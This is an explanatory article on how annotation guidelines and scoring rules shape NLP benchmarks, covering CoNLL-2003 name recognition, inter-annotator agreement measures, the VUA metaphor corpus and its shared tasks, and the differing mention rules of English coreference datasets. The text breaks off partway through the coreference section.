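# How annotation rules shape what NLP benchmarks measure

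## How an annotated benchmark is made and scored

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds programs to handle human language, such as programs that translate, answer questions, or pick out the names in a news report. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these programs. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark as giving a task a specific format, a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, and a metric for scoring a system's output. In one large family of benchmarks, the correct outputs are marks on a text. People pick out continuous stretches of words, called spans, and usually label each one. The spans may be names, metaphors, phrases that refer to the same person, or errors in a machine-written passage.

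The people who mark the spans (annotators) follow written annotation guidelines on what to mark, where each span starts and ends, and which label it gets. These guidelines largely determine what the dataset contains, and therefore what a score on it measures.

### From raw text to gold labels

CoNLL-2003 is a useful example because it is simple. It began as a competition in recognising names, and in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) describe how they built it. The English part consists of Reuters news stories, and its test set has 231 articles and 46,435 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Annotators at the University of Antwerp marked the names by hand and labelled each as a person (PER), an organisation (ORG), a location (LOC) or miscellaneous (MISC).

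The organisers' guidelines mostly followed those of an earlier competition, the Message Understanding Conferences, but they added some rules of their own. One was MISC, a category for names that fit no other, which included adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as "1000 Lakes Rally". Where one name sat inside another, the annotators usually marked only the outer one. These rules are conventions chosen from defensible alternatives, so someone can leave "Italian" unmarked without being wrong about Italy or English.

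Larger projects go through more steps. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects the recommended steps and checks whether 591 papers that introduce text datasets follow them. The organisers choose texts that contain the phenomenon to be annotated, list the labels and write the guidelines. Good guidelines define the phenomenon and the labels, give typical examples and explain how to label edge cases, according to *Corpus Linguistics*, the lecture notes of Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024). Instructions for online crowd workers often fit on one screen, while the manual that Wiegmann and colleagues cite for marking grammar in the Penn Treebank is 318 pages long.

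A small team then tries the guidelines on a pilot batch, ideally one with many hard cases, and the organisers rewrite the parts that caused the annotators trouble. The main annotation proceeds in batches, with a check after each. Changing the rules halfway can mean redoing the earlier batches. If several people have marked the same text, someone has to settle their disagreements, a step called adjudication. The final annotations, called the gold labels or the reference, count as the correct answers in the benchmark.

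Papers often skip annotation steps or do not report them. In Klie and colleagues' survey, only 22% of the papers that used human annotators mention a pilot study. About 60% describe their scheme, show the annotation interface or publish the guidelines in some form, but readers of the other 40% cannot find out what rules produced the items. Among papers where adjudication applies, 34% report a majority vote, 14% report manual curation, usually by skilled annotators, and 46% do not clearly say what they did. Klie and colleagues regard these figures as optimistic because they sampled from leading venues and popular datasets. Wiegmann and colleagues point out that voting also works poorly for spans. Three annotators choosing between "positive" and "negative" always produce a majority, but three annotators marking a phrase can each mark a different, overlapping stretch of text.

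### Precision, recall and F1

To score a system, the organisers give it the unmarked text and compare the spans it returns with the gold ones. CoNLL-2003 uses exact match: a returned span counts as correct only if its start, its end and its label all equal those of a gold span. Let *a* be the number of spans that match, *b* the number that appear only in the system's output, and *c* the number that appear only in the gold labels. Then

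$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}.$$

Precision is the share of the system's spans that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold spans that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The English test set of CoNLL-2003 contains 5,648 names. The best of the sixteen competing systems found 88.54% of them, about 5,000, and 88.99% of the spans it returned were correct, for an F1 of 88.76.

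Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct span, and penalizes it more than returning no span. A span that is one word too long adds one to *b* (a wrong answer) and one to *c* (a gold span not found), while returning nothing adds one only to *c*.

Two sensible sets of guidelines could annotate the sentence "Chicago beat the New York Knicks" differently. One might give a city name the team label when it stands for a team, and leave "the" out of the name. The other might label a city name as a location even when it stands for a team, and include "the" in the name.

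| | Spans marked | F1 of an output with [Chicago] ORG and [New York Knicks] ORG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold 1 | [Chicago] ORG, [New York Knicks] ORG | 1 |
| Gold 2 | [Chicago] LOC, [the New York Knicks] ORG | 0 |

Against gold 1 both spans match, so *a* = 2 and *b* = *c* = 0. Against gold 2 "Chicago" has the wrong label and the Knicks span starts one word late, so *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 2. The output is the same in both rows. This is a toy example of an ordinary case. *CONLL-2003 (State of the art)*, a page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, warns of the corpus's "very high ratio" of city names that stand for sports teams. Systems trained on data from the same guidelines can learn such conventions, and part of their score then reflects that learning.

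### How far annotators agree

Before trusting gold labels, researchers usually check whether different people following the same guidelines produce the same labels. They have two or more annotators mark the same text independently and measure inter-annotator agreement.

The obvious measure, the percentage of items with the same label, misleads because people agree by luck. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, imagine two annotators who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. But one annotator used "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so if both had labelled at random with those habits they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of the items. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the room above chance the annotators filled. With observed agreement $A_o$ and chance agreement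 $A_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35.$$

κ corrects agreement for chance, so that one is perfect agreement and zero is chance level. The correction lowers the score most when one label is much more common than the others. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a corpus for testing programs that remove personal information from documents, has annotators judge whether a span of text is confidential. They agree 97% of the time, but a version of κ for several annotators is only 0.30. Calculated from these two figures, the agreement expected by chance is about 96%.

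Krippendorff's alpha (α) is calculated from disagreement instead. It divides the amount of disagreement in the labels ($D_o$) by the amount that random labelling would produce ($D_e$) and subtracts the result from one, so α = 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$. It allows missing labels and any number of annotators, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Artstein and Poesio show that with two annotators and plain categories, α is nearly identical to Scott's π, which pools the two annotators' label frequencies before computing chance agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, is therefore slightly off in stating that α is equivalent to Cohen's κ in this case. For the 100 utterances κ is 0.348 and α is 0.344, so the distinction makes little difference there.

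κ can't be computed directly on free spans, because it needs a list of items that both annotators labelled, and free spans don't come with one. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I visited the NIH campus in MD". One annotator marks two locations, "the NIH campus" and "MD", and the other marks only "the NIH campus in MD". It is unclear how many decisions they made, or how many they agreed on.

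One solution is to treat each word as an item. The two annotators then agree on six of the seven words, which gives a κ of about 0.70, although they have no span in common. In longer texts, most words lie outside any span. *Wojood* (2022), which describes an Arabic corpus of names, explains that counting those words makes κ too high and leaving them out makes it too low.

The usual answer is F1. Researchers treat one annotator's spans as the gold labels and the other's as a system's output, and compute the score as above. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 alone. F1 makes no correction for chance, which sounds like a serious flaw, but in most span tasks it hardly matters. Suppose every possible stretch of words counts as an item, and let *d* be the number of stretches that neither annotator marked. Then

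$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)},$$

and as *d* grows this approaches 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. A 1,000-word article has about half a million possible stretches, so *d* is huge. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by another route: in long texts with few spans, chance agreement is small enough to ignore. In short texts dense with marks it isn't.

Klie and colleagues are less satisfied with F1 because it compares only two annotators at a time. They recommend a variant of α designed for spans, which accounts for partial overlap, though only one paper in their survey used it on this kind of task. Li and colleagues object that disagreements over irrelevant text can dominate α when the relevant spans are sparse. Klie and colleagues note that one α variant ignores the unmarked gaps between spans.

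*PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of names and terms from research on prion diseases, is an example of current reporting. Two annotators independently marked 70 abstracts, with an exact-match F1 of 81.78, a word-level κ of 81.05 and a Jaccard similarity of 69.17, all on a scale to 100. Jaccard similarity is the number of spans both annotators marked divided by the number of distinct spans marked by either. The paper calls these measures complementary. The κ does add information, but the Jaccard figure doesn't, because it always equals F1/(2 − F1) when both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

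It is hard to say whether 82 is good. People often cite 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels with κ and α, but Klie and colleagues call that cutoff arbitrary, and James finds no standard scale for F1. Even high agreement doesn't show that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Annotators trained on the second set of Chicago guidelines might agree perfectly with each other, yet their labels would score zero against those of a team trained on the first set.

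### Construct and operationalisation

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct, a term from psychology, as an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that a test is meant to measure. Intelligence is the classic example, and the ability to recognise names is another. The operationalisation is everything concrete that turns the construct into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count annotation guidelines, scoring rules and aggregation methods as measuring instruments, just as they do classifiers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They narrow that idea to a definition, then to observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and only then write guidelines for how annotators should count the patterns.

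Subramonian and colleagues distinguish objections to how a benchmark defines its task from objections to how it measures performance. For example, someone who thinks "Italian" should not be labeled in name recognition disagrees with CoNLL-2003 about the task, while someone who accepts the task but thinks one misplaced "the" should not make a whole name count as wrong disagrees about the measurement. When Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common tasks, no task got the top mark from everyone.

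### Why composition matters

Suppose a company wants to know how well systems find the names of organisations. The organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set are then target items, the ones the benchmark's users care about, and everything else is non-target. Organisations make up 1,661 of the 5,648 names, or 29%. A benchmark's composition is the set of such shares.

Overall recall depends on the composition in a simple way. Group the gold items by type, and let $w_t$ be the share of items that belong to type *t* and $R_t$ a system's recall on that type. Then

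$$R = \sum_t w_t R_t .$$

In an invented example, system A has a recall of 0.5 on target items and 0.9 on non-target items, and system B has 0.6 and 0.7.

| Share of non-target items | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 |

B is better at what the user wants in both rows, and it loses the first one by 11 points. The order flips when non-target items make up exactly a third of the benchmark. (Precision is a weighted average too, but its weights are the shares of each type in the system's own output, so they differ from one system to the next.)

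Smaller shifts in the mix of entity types also affect scores. MISC names make up 12% of the names in the English test set of CoNLL-2003 and 18% in the German one. A system with a recall of 0.60 on MISC and 0.95 on the other three types in both languages would have an overall recall of 0.907 in English and 0.886 in German. For comparison, the two best English systems in the 2003 competition were less than half a point of F1 apart.

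With CoNLL-2003, this problem is easy to fix because organisations have their own label, so anyone can compute recall on them separately. The problem is much harder to fix when target and non-target items share a label, because the published data don't distinguish them and only an overall score can be computed.

Annotation guidelines determine what share of a text gets labeled in benchmarks of metaphor, coreference (working out which phrases refer to the same thing), names, and errors in machine-written text. Different guidelines would have produced different items from the same texts, and perhaps a different top-scoring system.

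## Metaphor detection: a benchmark filled with prepositions and stock phrases

Metaphor detection is the task of deciding, for each word in a text, whether the writer used it metaphorically. The standard English benchmark is the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus (VUA). Researchers at VU University Amsterdam took 117 fragments of academic writing, news, fiction and conversation from the British National Corpus, totaling 186,673 words, and judged every word. Each span is usually one word long, so its boundaries are not in dispute. But the annotation guidelines define metaphor far more broadly than most people would, so a vivid figure of speech gets the same label as the "in" of "in July".

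### How annotators decide that a word is a metaphor

The rules started as the metaphor identification procedure (MIP), which the Pragglejaz Group (2007), a group of metaphor researchers, designed for marking metaphorically used words. An annotator works through these steps:

1. Read the whole text to get a general understanding of it.
2. Divide it into lexical units, which are mostly single words.
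3. For each unit, establish what it means in this context.
4. Check whether the unit has a more basic present-day meaning in other contexts. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, historically older or related to bodily action.
5. If it has one, decide whether the contextual meaning contrasts with the basic meaning but can be understood by comparison with it. If so, mark the unit as metaphorical.

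Three examples show how broad the benchmark's definition of metaphor is. The first two come from *Finding Challenging Metaphors that Confuse Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2024), and the third from *When is a Metaphor Actually Novel* (Reimann and Scheffler, 2024).

| Word | Meaning in context | More basic meaning | Do dictionaries list the contextual meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
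| "in" (in debt) | in a state of owing money | inside a container or bounded area | yes |
| "valuable" (valuable experience) | useful and important | worth a lot of money | yes |
| "gulping" ("You can almost hear the soil gulping") | soaking up water | swallowing or gasping, as a person does | no |

In each row the two meanings contrast, and a reader can get from one to the other by comparison: debt is like a place one can be inside, usefulness is like a high price, and the soil is like a thirsty person. Annotators therefore mark all three words. (The comparison condition does exclude some words. The bark of a tree has nothing to do with the bark of a dog, so neither is a metaphor for the other.)

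The Pragglejaz Group says that a word's basic meaning need not be its most frequent one, which is why so many ordinary words qualify as metaphorical. Li and colleagues found that the most frequent sense of "valuable" is "useful and important" in SemCor, a corpus in which annotators have tagged words with their dictionary senses. Under MIP, a sense's frequency doesn't affect whether the word counts as a metaphor, and neither does whether the writer intended a figure of speech or whether any reader would notice one.

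Analysts also need conventions for deciding which meaning of a word is "basic". *One small step for MIP towards automated metaphor identification* (2013) describes a team that needed general rules to decide this when the words referred to colours, chemical processes and sharp objects.

The Amsterdam team extended MIP into a longer procedure, MIPVU. Kaal and Dorst explain in *Metaphor in discourse* that MIP only covers words whose meaning has shifted. In "This tree stands like a proud man", "proud" and "man" keep their basic meanings, but the sentence compares a tree to a person. MIPVU marks such words as direct metaphors. The MIPVU manual by Steen and colleagues also covers words that stand in for metaphorical ones. In "As the weather broke up, so did their friendship", annotators mark "did" because it replaces a metaphorical "broke up". By the same rule, "it" or "this" can count as a metaphor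 when it refers back to one.

The Amsterdam annotators agreed closely, with a κ above 0.8, so trained people can evidently apply this broad rule consistently. Their agreement does not show that the rule picks out what the users of a benchmark mean by "metaphor".

### Which words carry the marks

Li and colleagues sorted the marked words of VUA by word class.

| Word class | Marked words | Share |
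| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositions | 5,621 | 30% |
| Verbs | 4,587 | 25% |
| Nouns | 3,966 | 21% |
| Adjectives | 1,513 | 8% |
| Determiners | 1,417 | 8% |
| Adverbs | 1,067 | 6% |
| Auxiliaries | 465 | 2% |

Prepositions are the largest class, making up "over 25%" of all metaphors according to Li and colleagues. More than nine in ten of the determiners marked as metaphors are "that", "this" or "these". The most frequent verbs are forms of "make", "get", "see" and "take", and the most frequent nouns include "way", "thing" and "point".

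Li and colleagues describe their count as covering the VUA test set of over 22,000 items, but its classes add up to 18,636 metaphors, and the test set in common use has only about 4,000 (18% of 22,196 words). They almost certainly counted the training file that goes with it, which has 160,154 words, 12.0% of them metaphors, or about 19,200, according to Uduehi and Bunescu (2023) in *An Expectation-Realization Model for Metaphor Detection*. Their list of the most frequent prepositions is also wrong. It has the same words and counts as their list of adverbs ("up", "out", "back", "down", "where"), so someone must have copied one into the other. Their text also ranks determiners right after nouns, although their figures put adjectives in between.

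The main finding holds despite these errors. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) report in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* that the whole corpus has 24,762 marked words, of which 15,155 are content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The other 39% are function words such as prepositions and determiners. Li and colleagues found a similar share, 40%, for prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries together.

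### Which words the competitions score

Whether the prepositions affect a system's score depends on which release of the data it is tested on. Most published results come from two shared tasks, competitions in which every team trains and tests on the same data. *A Report on the 2018 VUA Metaphor Detection Shared Task* (Leong, Beigman Klebanov and Shutova, 2018) describes the first, and *A Report on the 2020 VUA and TOEFL Metaphor Detection Shared Task* (Leong, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2020) describes the second. Both had a track for verbs and a track named "All POS" (all parts of speech). Despite its name, the "All POS" track covers only content words, so the "in" of "in debt" and the "this" of "this way" were not scored. It also leaves out every form of "be", "do" and "have".

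| Data | Words to judge | Metaphors | Function words included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corpus | 186,673 | 24,762 (13%) | yes |
| Shared-task training set | 72,611 | about 11,000 (15%) | no |
| Shared-task test set | 22,196 | about 4,000 (18%) | no |
| Training file described by Uduehi and Bunescu | 160,154 | about 19,200 (12%) | yes |

(The figure of 11,000 comes from adding up the 2018 report's percentages for each genre. The 2020 report gives 18% for the training set too, but that would put more content-word metaphors in the two sets than the whole corpus has.)

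The last row is odd because Uduehi and Bunescu pair that training file with a test file of 22,196 words, the same number as in the shared tasks. Judging by the file sizes, a system that uses this pair is trained on thousands of marked prepositions and then tested on none.

The choice of which words to score also changes how much each part of speech counts. Verbs are a quarter of the words marked as metaphors in the count by Li and colleagues, but about 44% of the metaphors in the shared-task test set, so a system's recall on verbs counts almost twice as much there. Several other papers from 2018 to 2020 did score function words, and Leong and colleagues warn in a footnote that those results are not directly comparable with theirs. Two F1 scores "on VUA" can therefore cover quite different sets of words.

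The best content-word F1 rose from 0.651 in 2018 to 0.769 in 2020, when DeepMet, a system built on the language model RoBERTa, won. Its F1 was 0.810 on academic prose and 0.681 on conversation. Annotators had marked 24% of the content words in the academic test texts as metaphors and 10% in the conversations, and F1 tends to be lower on a rarer label even for an equally capable system. Some of the gap may therefore come from how common MIPVU-style metaphors are in each genre.

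Corpora annotated under other guidelines allow a rough check on how much the definition of metaphor matters. The 2020 competition had a second dataset, essays by learners of English, in which annotators marked only metaphors that help the writer's argument, such as "drain" in a complaint that some policy would drain resources. They marked 7% of the content words in the training essays. Scores were on average 4 points lower than on VUA, but the teams ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 between their ranks on the two datasets. So the same kind of system did best under the narrower definition. However, the teams had training data labelled under each set of rules, so they could learn each convention separately.

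Uduehi and Bunescu found a larger difference in scores. Their system reached an F1 of 72.6 on VUA and 85.5 on the LCC dataset, where annotators had rated metaphors on a scale from 0 to 3. They attribute the gap to the breadth of VUA, which counts "almost any non-literal use" as a metaphor, including idioms that a system can only memorise. But they also kept only the LCC words rated 0 or 3, which made that dataset easier by removing the doubtful cases.

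### Conventional and novel metaphors

A metaphor is conventional if its figurative sense has become an ordinary meaning of the word, as with "valuable", and novel if it hasn't. People who test systems on figurative language mostly care about novel metaphors. VUA contains few of them, though the exact number depends on how one judges novelty.

In 2018 Do Dinh and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the most novel and the most conventional from sets of four content words marked as metaphors. They turned the choices into scores from −1 to +1 and counted anything above 0.5 as novel, which gave 353 of the 15,155 marked content words, or 2.3%. Reimann and Scheffler instead looked up the contextual meanings of 1,160 candidates in the Longman dictionary and called a metaphor novel if its meaning wasn't there. Two annotators found 421 novel metaphors this way, with an agreement of κ = 0.73.

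These totals are similar, but the two methods pick out mostly different words. With a slightly lower threshold of 0.45, the crowd scores give 536 novel metaphors, of which only 139 are also novel according to the dictionary. "Gulping" scored 0.303, so the crowd method misses it. "Gripped", in a sentence about an atmosphere that gripped corporate America, scored 0.545, so the crowd method counts it as novel although the dictionary lists that sense.

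The crowd seems to have reacted partly to how rare a word is, since the scores correlate at about −0.6 with word frequency. The scores are also noisy. For example, the two instances of "block" in "block by block" got 0.176 and −0.029.

Momen and colleagues found further signs of this when they compared the novelty labels with surprisal, which is high when a language model gives a word a low probability in its sentence. On VUA the correlation was moderate, and it got weaker as the models got larger. On two sets of sentences written to use the same words in conventional and in novel ways, it generally got stronger with model size. Momen and colleagues suggest word frequency as the explanation, since only the specially written sentences hold it constant.

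Novel metaphors hardly affect the overall score under either definition. The shared-task test set has 103 metaphors that are novel by the dictionary definition, about 2.6% of all its metaphors. When Reimann and Scheffler retrained DeepMet, it found 75% of all metaphors and 63% of these novel ones. If it had missed all 103, its overall recall would have dropped by less than two points.

### Do the marked words cause errors?

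Researchers often justify metaphor detection by saying that metaphors cause errors in other language software, such as translation programs. Li and colleagues tested this with five small tasks built from random metaphors in VUA and literal uses of the same words. In the inference task, for example, a system had to determine whether "the view put forward by John Harris" means the same as "the opinion put forward by John Harris". One metaphor in the translation task was "around" in "around 11,000 pounds". Four of the tasks had 200 metaphorical and 200 literal items each, and the fifth had 100 of each.

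| Task | System | Accuracy on metaphors | Accuracy on literal uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference (same meaning or not) | RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| English to Chinese translation | Google Translate | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Choosing the right dictionary sense | a specialised classifier | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | RoBERTa | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Relation that a preposition expresses | GPT-3 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

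The differences are tiny, amounting to two sentences out of 200 in translation. In sentiment analysis, the systems did better on the metaphors, although Li and colleagues list it among the tasks where metaphors may cause more confusion. They conclude that most VUA metaphors pose little difficulty.

That is probably right, but the experiment can't show it precisely. With 200 items on each side, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points in either direction, so a real effect of five points could have gone unnoticed. Some literal items were also poorly matched. The literal partner of "the view put forward", for example, was "we view the sun rise", where "view" is a verb. And because the sample was random, only about five of each 200 metaphors would have been novel by the crowd's standard, so the test included few of the metaphors most likely to cause trouble. RoBERTa and GPT-3 date from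 2019 and 2020, so their accuracies are out of date. Much stronger models are presumably no worse at phrases like "around 11,000 pounds".

### Selecting metaphors that a model gets wrong

Li and colleagues then went looking for the difficult cases. Their method starts from the fact that RoBERTa represents each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers, a point in a space. They trained the model further so that occurrences with the same dictionary sense move together and those with different senses move apart. For each occurrence they then took the *k* nearest occurrences of the same word, where *k* is the number of examples with that sense, and computed

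$$\varphi = \frac{s}{k},$$

where *s* is how many of those neighbours share its sense. A high φ means that RoBERTa keeps the sense apart from the others. One use of "act", meaning something people do, landed among uses that mean part of a play, and its φ was 1/19. A metaphorical use with φ below 0.8 counted as a hard metaphor.

This gave about 21,000 examples, but they cover only 110 metaphorical senses of 82 words. Performance was clearly worse on the metaphorical uses than on literal ones. Translation accuracy dropped by 16 points for DeepL and 18 for Google Translate, and inference accuracy dropped by 6 to 7 points. Question answering dropped by 2 to 3 points according to the results section, but by 4 according to the abstract. Google Translate, for example, translated a phrase about prejudices that "eat up" a country's resources as literal eating.

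Some of this was bound to happen, since Li and colleagues chose the examples because RoBERTa confuses them and then included RoBERTa in the inference and question-answering tests. The translation results are more convincing, because Google Translate and DeepL played no part in the selection. It's less clear that metaphor is the cause. The literal examples had to be close to the metaphors in RoBERTa's space but did not need a low φ themselves, and Li and colleagues say their method would find any word use that a model confuses, metaphorical or not.

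This kind of hardness also has little to do with how striking people find a metaphor. For many senses, φ ranged from 0 to 0.8 depending on the sentence. "Arm", meaning part of a piece of furniture, scored zero in a sentence about furniture piled high, and Li and colleagues could not see why that sentence was harder than the high-scoring ones about machine arms. They suggest that each research team select the hard metaphors for its own base model. That may help a team improve its model, but different teams would then have different test sets, so their scores would not be comparable.

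MelBERT, a detection system that its developers trained on VUA, produced many false alarms on Li and colleagues' new dataset, where its precision was 25 points lower than on VUA. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training, from which it learned to call nearly everything a metaphor except the most basic uses. This habit helps its score on VUA but hurts it on the new dataset, which uses a narrower definition of metaphor tied to dictionary senses.

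### Guessing from the word or from the sentence

Judging whether a word is metaphorical requires comparing it with its context, so a system that sees only the word or only the context should do badly. Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados tested this in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets* (2023) by training BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, in three ways: on the sentence with the word marked, on the word alone, and on the sentence with the word hidden. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for metaphorical and literal words.

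| VUA data | Word and sentence | Word only | Sentence only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared task, content words | 82.2 | 73.1 | 66.5 |
| Shared task, verbs | 82.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Resampled by Boisson and colleagues | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 |

On the content words of the shared task, a system that labels every word literal would get a macro-F1 of about 45. BERT gets three quarters of the way from there to its full score when it is given only the words, without their sentences. It can do this because many words nearly always get the same label in VUA, so learning each word's usual label is enough to get much of the score. Among the verbs in the training data, for instance, annotators marked "break" as a metaphor 92% of the time and "expect" 8% of the time.

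Boisson and colleagues built the resampled version to weaken this shortcut. Where possible, they took the literal examples from words that also occur as metaphors somewhere in the corpus. The word alone then helps much less, and both partial systems score about ten points or more below the full one. VUA is still less prone to shortcuts than some datasets that researchers wrote by hand. On one set of sentences from psychology experiments, BERT scored 87.4 with the target word and 85.8 without it.

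Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word*, studied how well a system handles verbs it has never seen in training. They removed every instance of 30 verbs from the VUA training data, trained RoBERTa on the rest, and tested it on 600 uses of those verbs, half of them metaphorical. For comparison, they tested it on 300 uses of 30 verbs that had stayed in the training data.

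| What the system sees | F1, verbs in training | F1, verbs left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb and sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 |
| Sentence only | 0.746 | 0.681 |
| Verb only | 0.689 | 0.551 |

Hiding the verb made no difference to F1 on the missing verbs. Kurtyigit and colleagues call the performance on those verbs robust and compare it with the 0.5 of a random guesser. But a system that calls everything a metaphor would get 0.667 on such a balanced set, almost the same as the full system's 0.672. F1 can make the system look better or worse than it was, depending on the baseline. The reported precision and recall imply that the full system was right on about 72% of the missing verbs' uses, against 50% for random guessing or for calling everything a metaphor. It had learned something from context that carries over to new verbs, but it found only 57% of their metaphorical uses, compared with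 78% for the verbs it had trained on.

The missing verbs include common ones such as "make", "go", "feel" and "put". RoBERTa had certainly seen these before this training, but it lacked examples of how MIPVU annotators label them. So part of the VUA score seems to reflect having learned which uses of common verbs the annotators mark, though perhaps less than the 14-point gap suggests. Even with the verb hidden, the system scored 6 points higher on the verbs from training, so the test sentences containing them may have been easier.

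### Results from newer models

Recent work on larger language models is consistent with this pattern but does not settle the question. Wu (2026), in *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification*, compared systems on a Chinese corpus with MIPVU-style labels. Qwen3.5-9B, a generative model with nine billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.616 after fine-tuning, while a version of MelBERT, built on a much older and smaller kind of model, reached 0.728. Their precision was similar, but Qwen missed many more of the marked words. Wu attributes this to Qwen having to write out a list of metaphors instead of giving each word a probability, and to a training method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Several other ways of posing the task to Qwen failed because of their output format.

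Wu reports that, for English, Fuoli and colleagues (2025) compared giving language models careful instructions, letting them retrieve relevant material, and training them on labelled examples. Training worked best. We would expect this if much of the task is learning a convention, because a model that understands "in debt" may not label "in" as a metaphor until it has been trained on annotators' labels. But training on examples helps with many tasks, so the result doesn't prove this explanation.

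A nine-billion-parameter model is also far from the strongest of 2026. A low score from a stronger model would still be hard to interpret, because VUA tests only whether a word is a metaphor, not what it means.

### A corpus built for a theory of metaphor

None of this makes VUA a bad corpus to a linguist. *Finding Metaphor in Discourse* (Steen, 2007) places the Pragglejaz procedure within cognitive linguistics. In the tradition that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson started in 1980, metaphor is mainly a way of thinking, in which people understand one domain of experience through another. "Attacking" an argument treats arguing as war, and "in debt" treats a financial state as a place. Both phrases are evidence of this way of thinking, however worn they are.

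*Metaphor in usage*, which describes how the corpus was made, defines metaphor as a "potential cross-domain mapping in conceptual structure" and finds that one lexical unit in seven and a half is related to metaphor. For that research question, leaving out prepositions or dead metaphors would have discarded relevant data from the start. It would also have required annotators to judge whether a metaphor is striking enough to count, which MIP avoids.

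The mismatch arose when computer scientists reused the corpus. Leong and colleagues chose VUA for the first shared task because of its size, availability, reliable annotation and popularity. Those reasons are sensible, but they don't concern what the labels mean. Their report introduces metaphor with examples such as "Authority is a chair, it needs legs to stand", while the metaphors labelled in the corpus are mostly words like "make", "way" and "in". Li and colleagues describe this as a disagreement between linguists and the NLP community over which metaphors are interesting. They take no position on what a metaphor is and examine only which ones cause errors.

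Users who want a narrower benchmark can filter VUA by word class, as the shared tasks did, and can use the novelty labels to compute a system's recall on novel metaphors separately. Precision on novel metaphors is harder to compute, because a system that only outputs "metaphor" or "literal" doesn't distinguish novel metaphors from conventional ones. The test set also has only 103 dictionary-novel metaphors, so a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of more than nine points either way, which is wider than most of the gaps between the systems that Reimann and Scheffler compared.

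## Coreference: which mentions are marked at all

The guidelines for OntoNotes, the benchmark most researchers use for English coreference, exclude many phrases that a user would expect to find, whereas VUA's guidelines include words that many users would leave out.

Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, like "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up before he went to school". A coreference system has to find the mentions in a document and sort them into groups, one for each person, object or event. The gold labels are the annotators' grouping. If a story mentions a taxi only once, "a taxi" is a singleton, a group of one.

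Cases like Robert's are easy. Datasets differ on which other phrases annotators should mark, and on which pairs of phrases count as referring to the same thing.

### Seven rules that differ

*Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) compares the annotation rules of three large datasets. Experts annotated OntoNotes, about 1.6 million words of news, conversation, web pages and biblical text. University students annotated PreCo, 12.5 million words of reading passages, mostly from English exams for Chinese school pupils. Phrase Detectives covers Wikipedia, fiction and technical text; players of an online game labelled its training set, and experts labelled its test set. Several examples below come from the PreCo paper (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2018).

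| Type | Example | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singletons | a phrase that nothing else refers to | not marked | marked | marked |
| Generic nouns | "Parents are usually busy. Parents should get involved." | linked only to a pronoun or a definite phrase (except in headlines) | linked | linked |
| Verbs | "Sales grew 10%. The growth is exciting." | "grew" linked to "the growth" | usually not linked | not linked |
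| Appositives | "John, a linguist I know" | marked, but not as coreference | both parts and the whole phrase linked | marked, but not as coreference |
| "X is Y" | "John is a good teacher" | not marked | linked | marked, but not as coreference |
| Nested mentions | "he himself" | only the larger one, if both have the same main word | both marked | allowed, with few restrictions |
| Noun modifiers | "Wheat is important. Wheat fields are everywhere." | proper names only | linked | no explicit restriction |

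PreCo's guidelines aren't public, so its column rests on Chen and colleagues' description and on the data.

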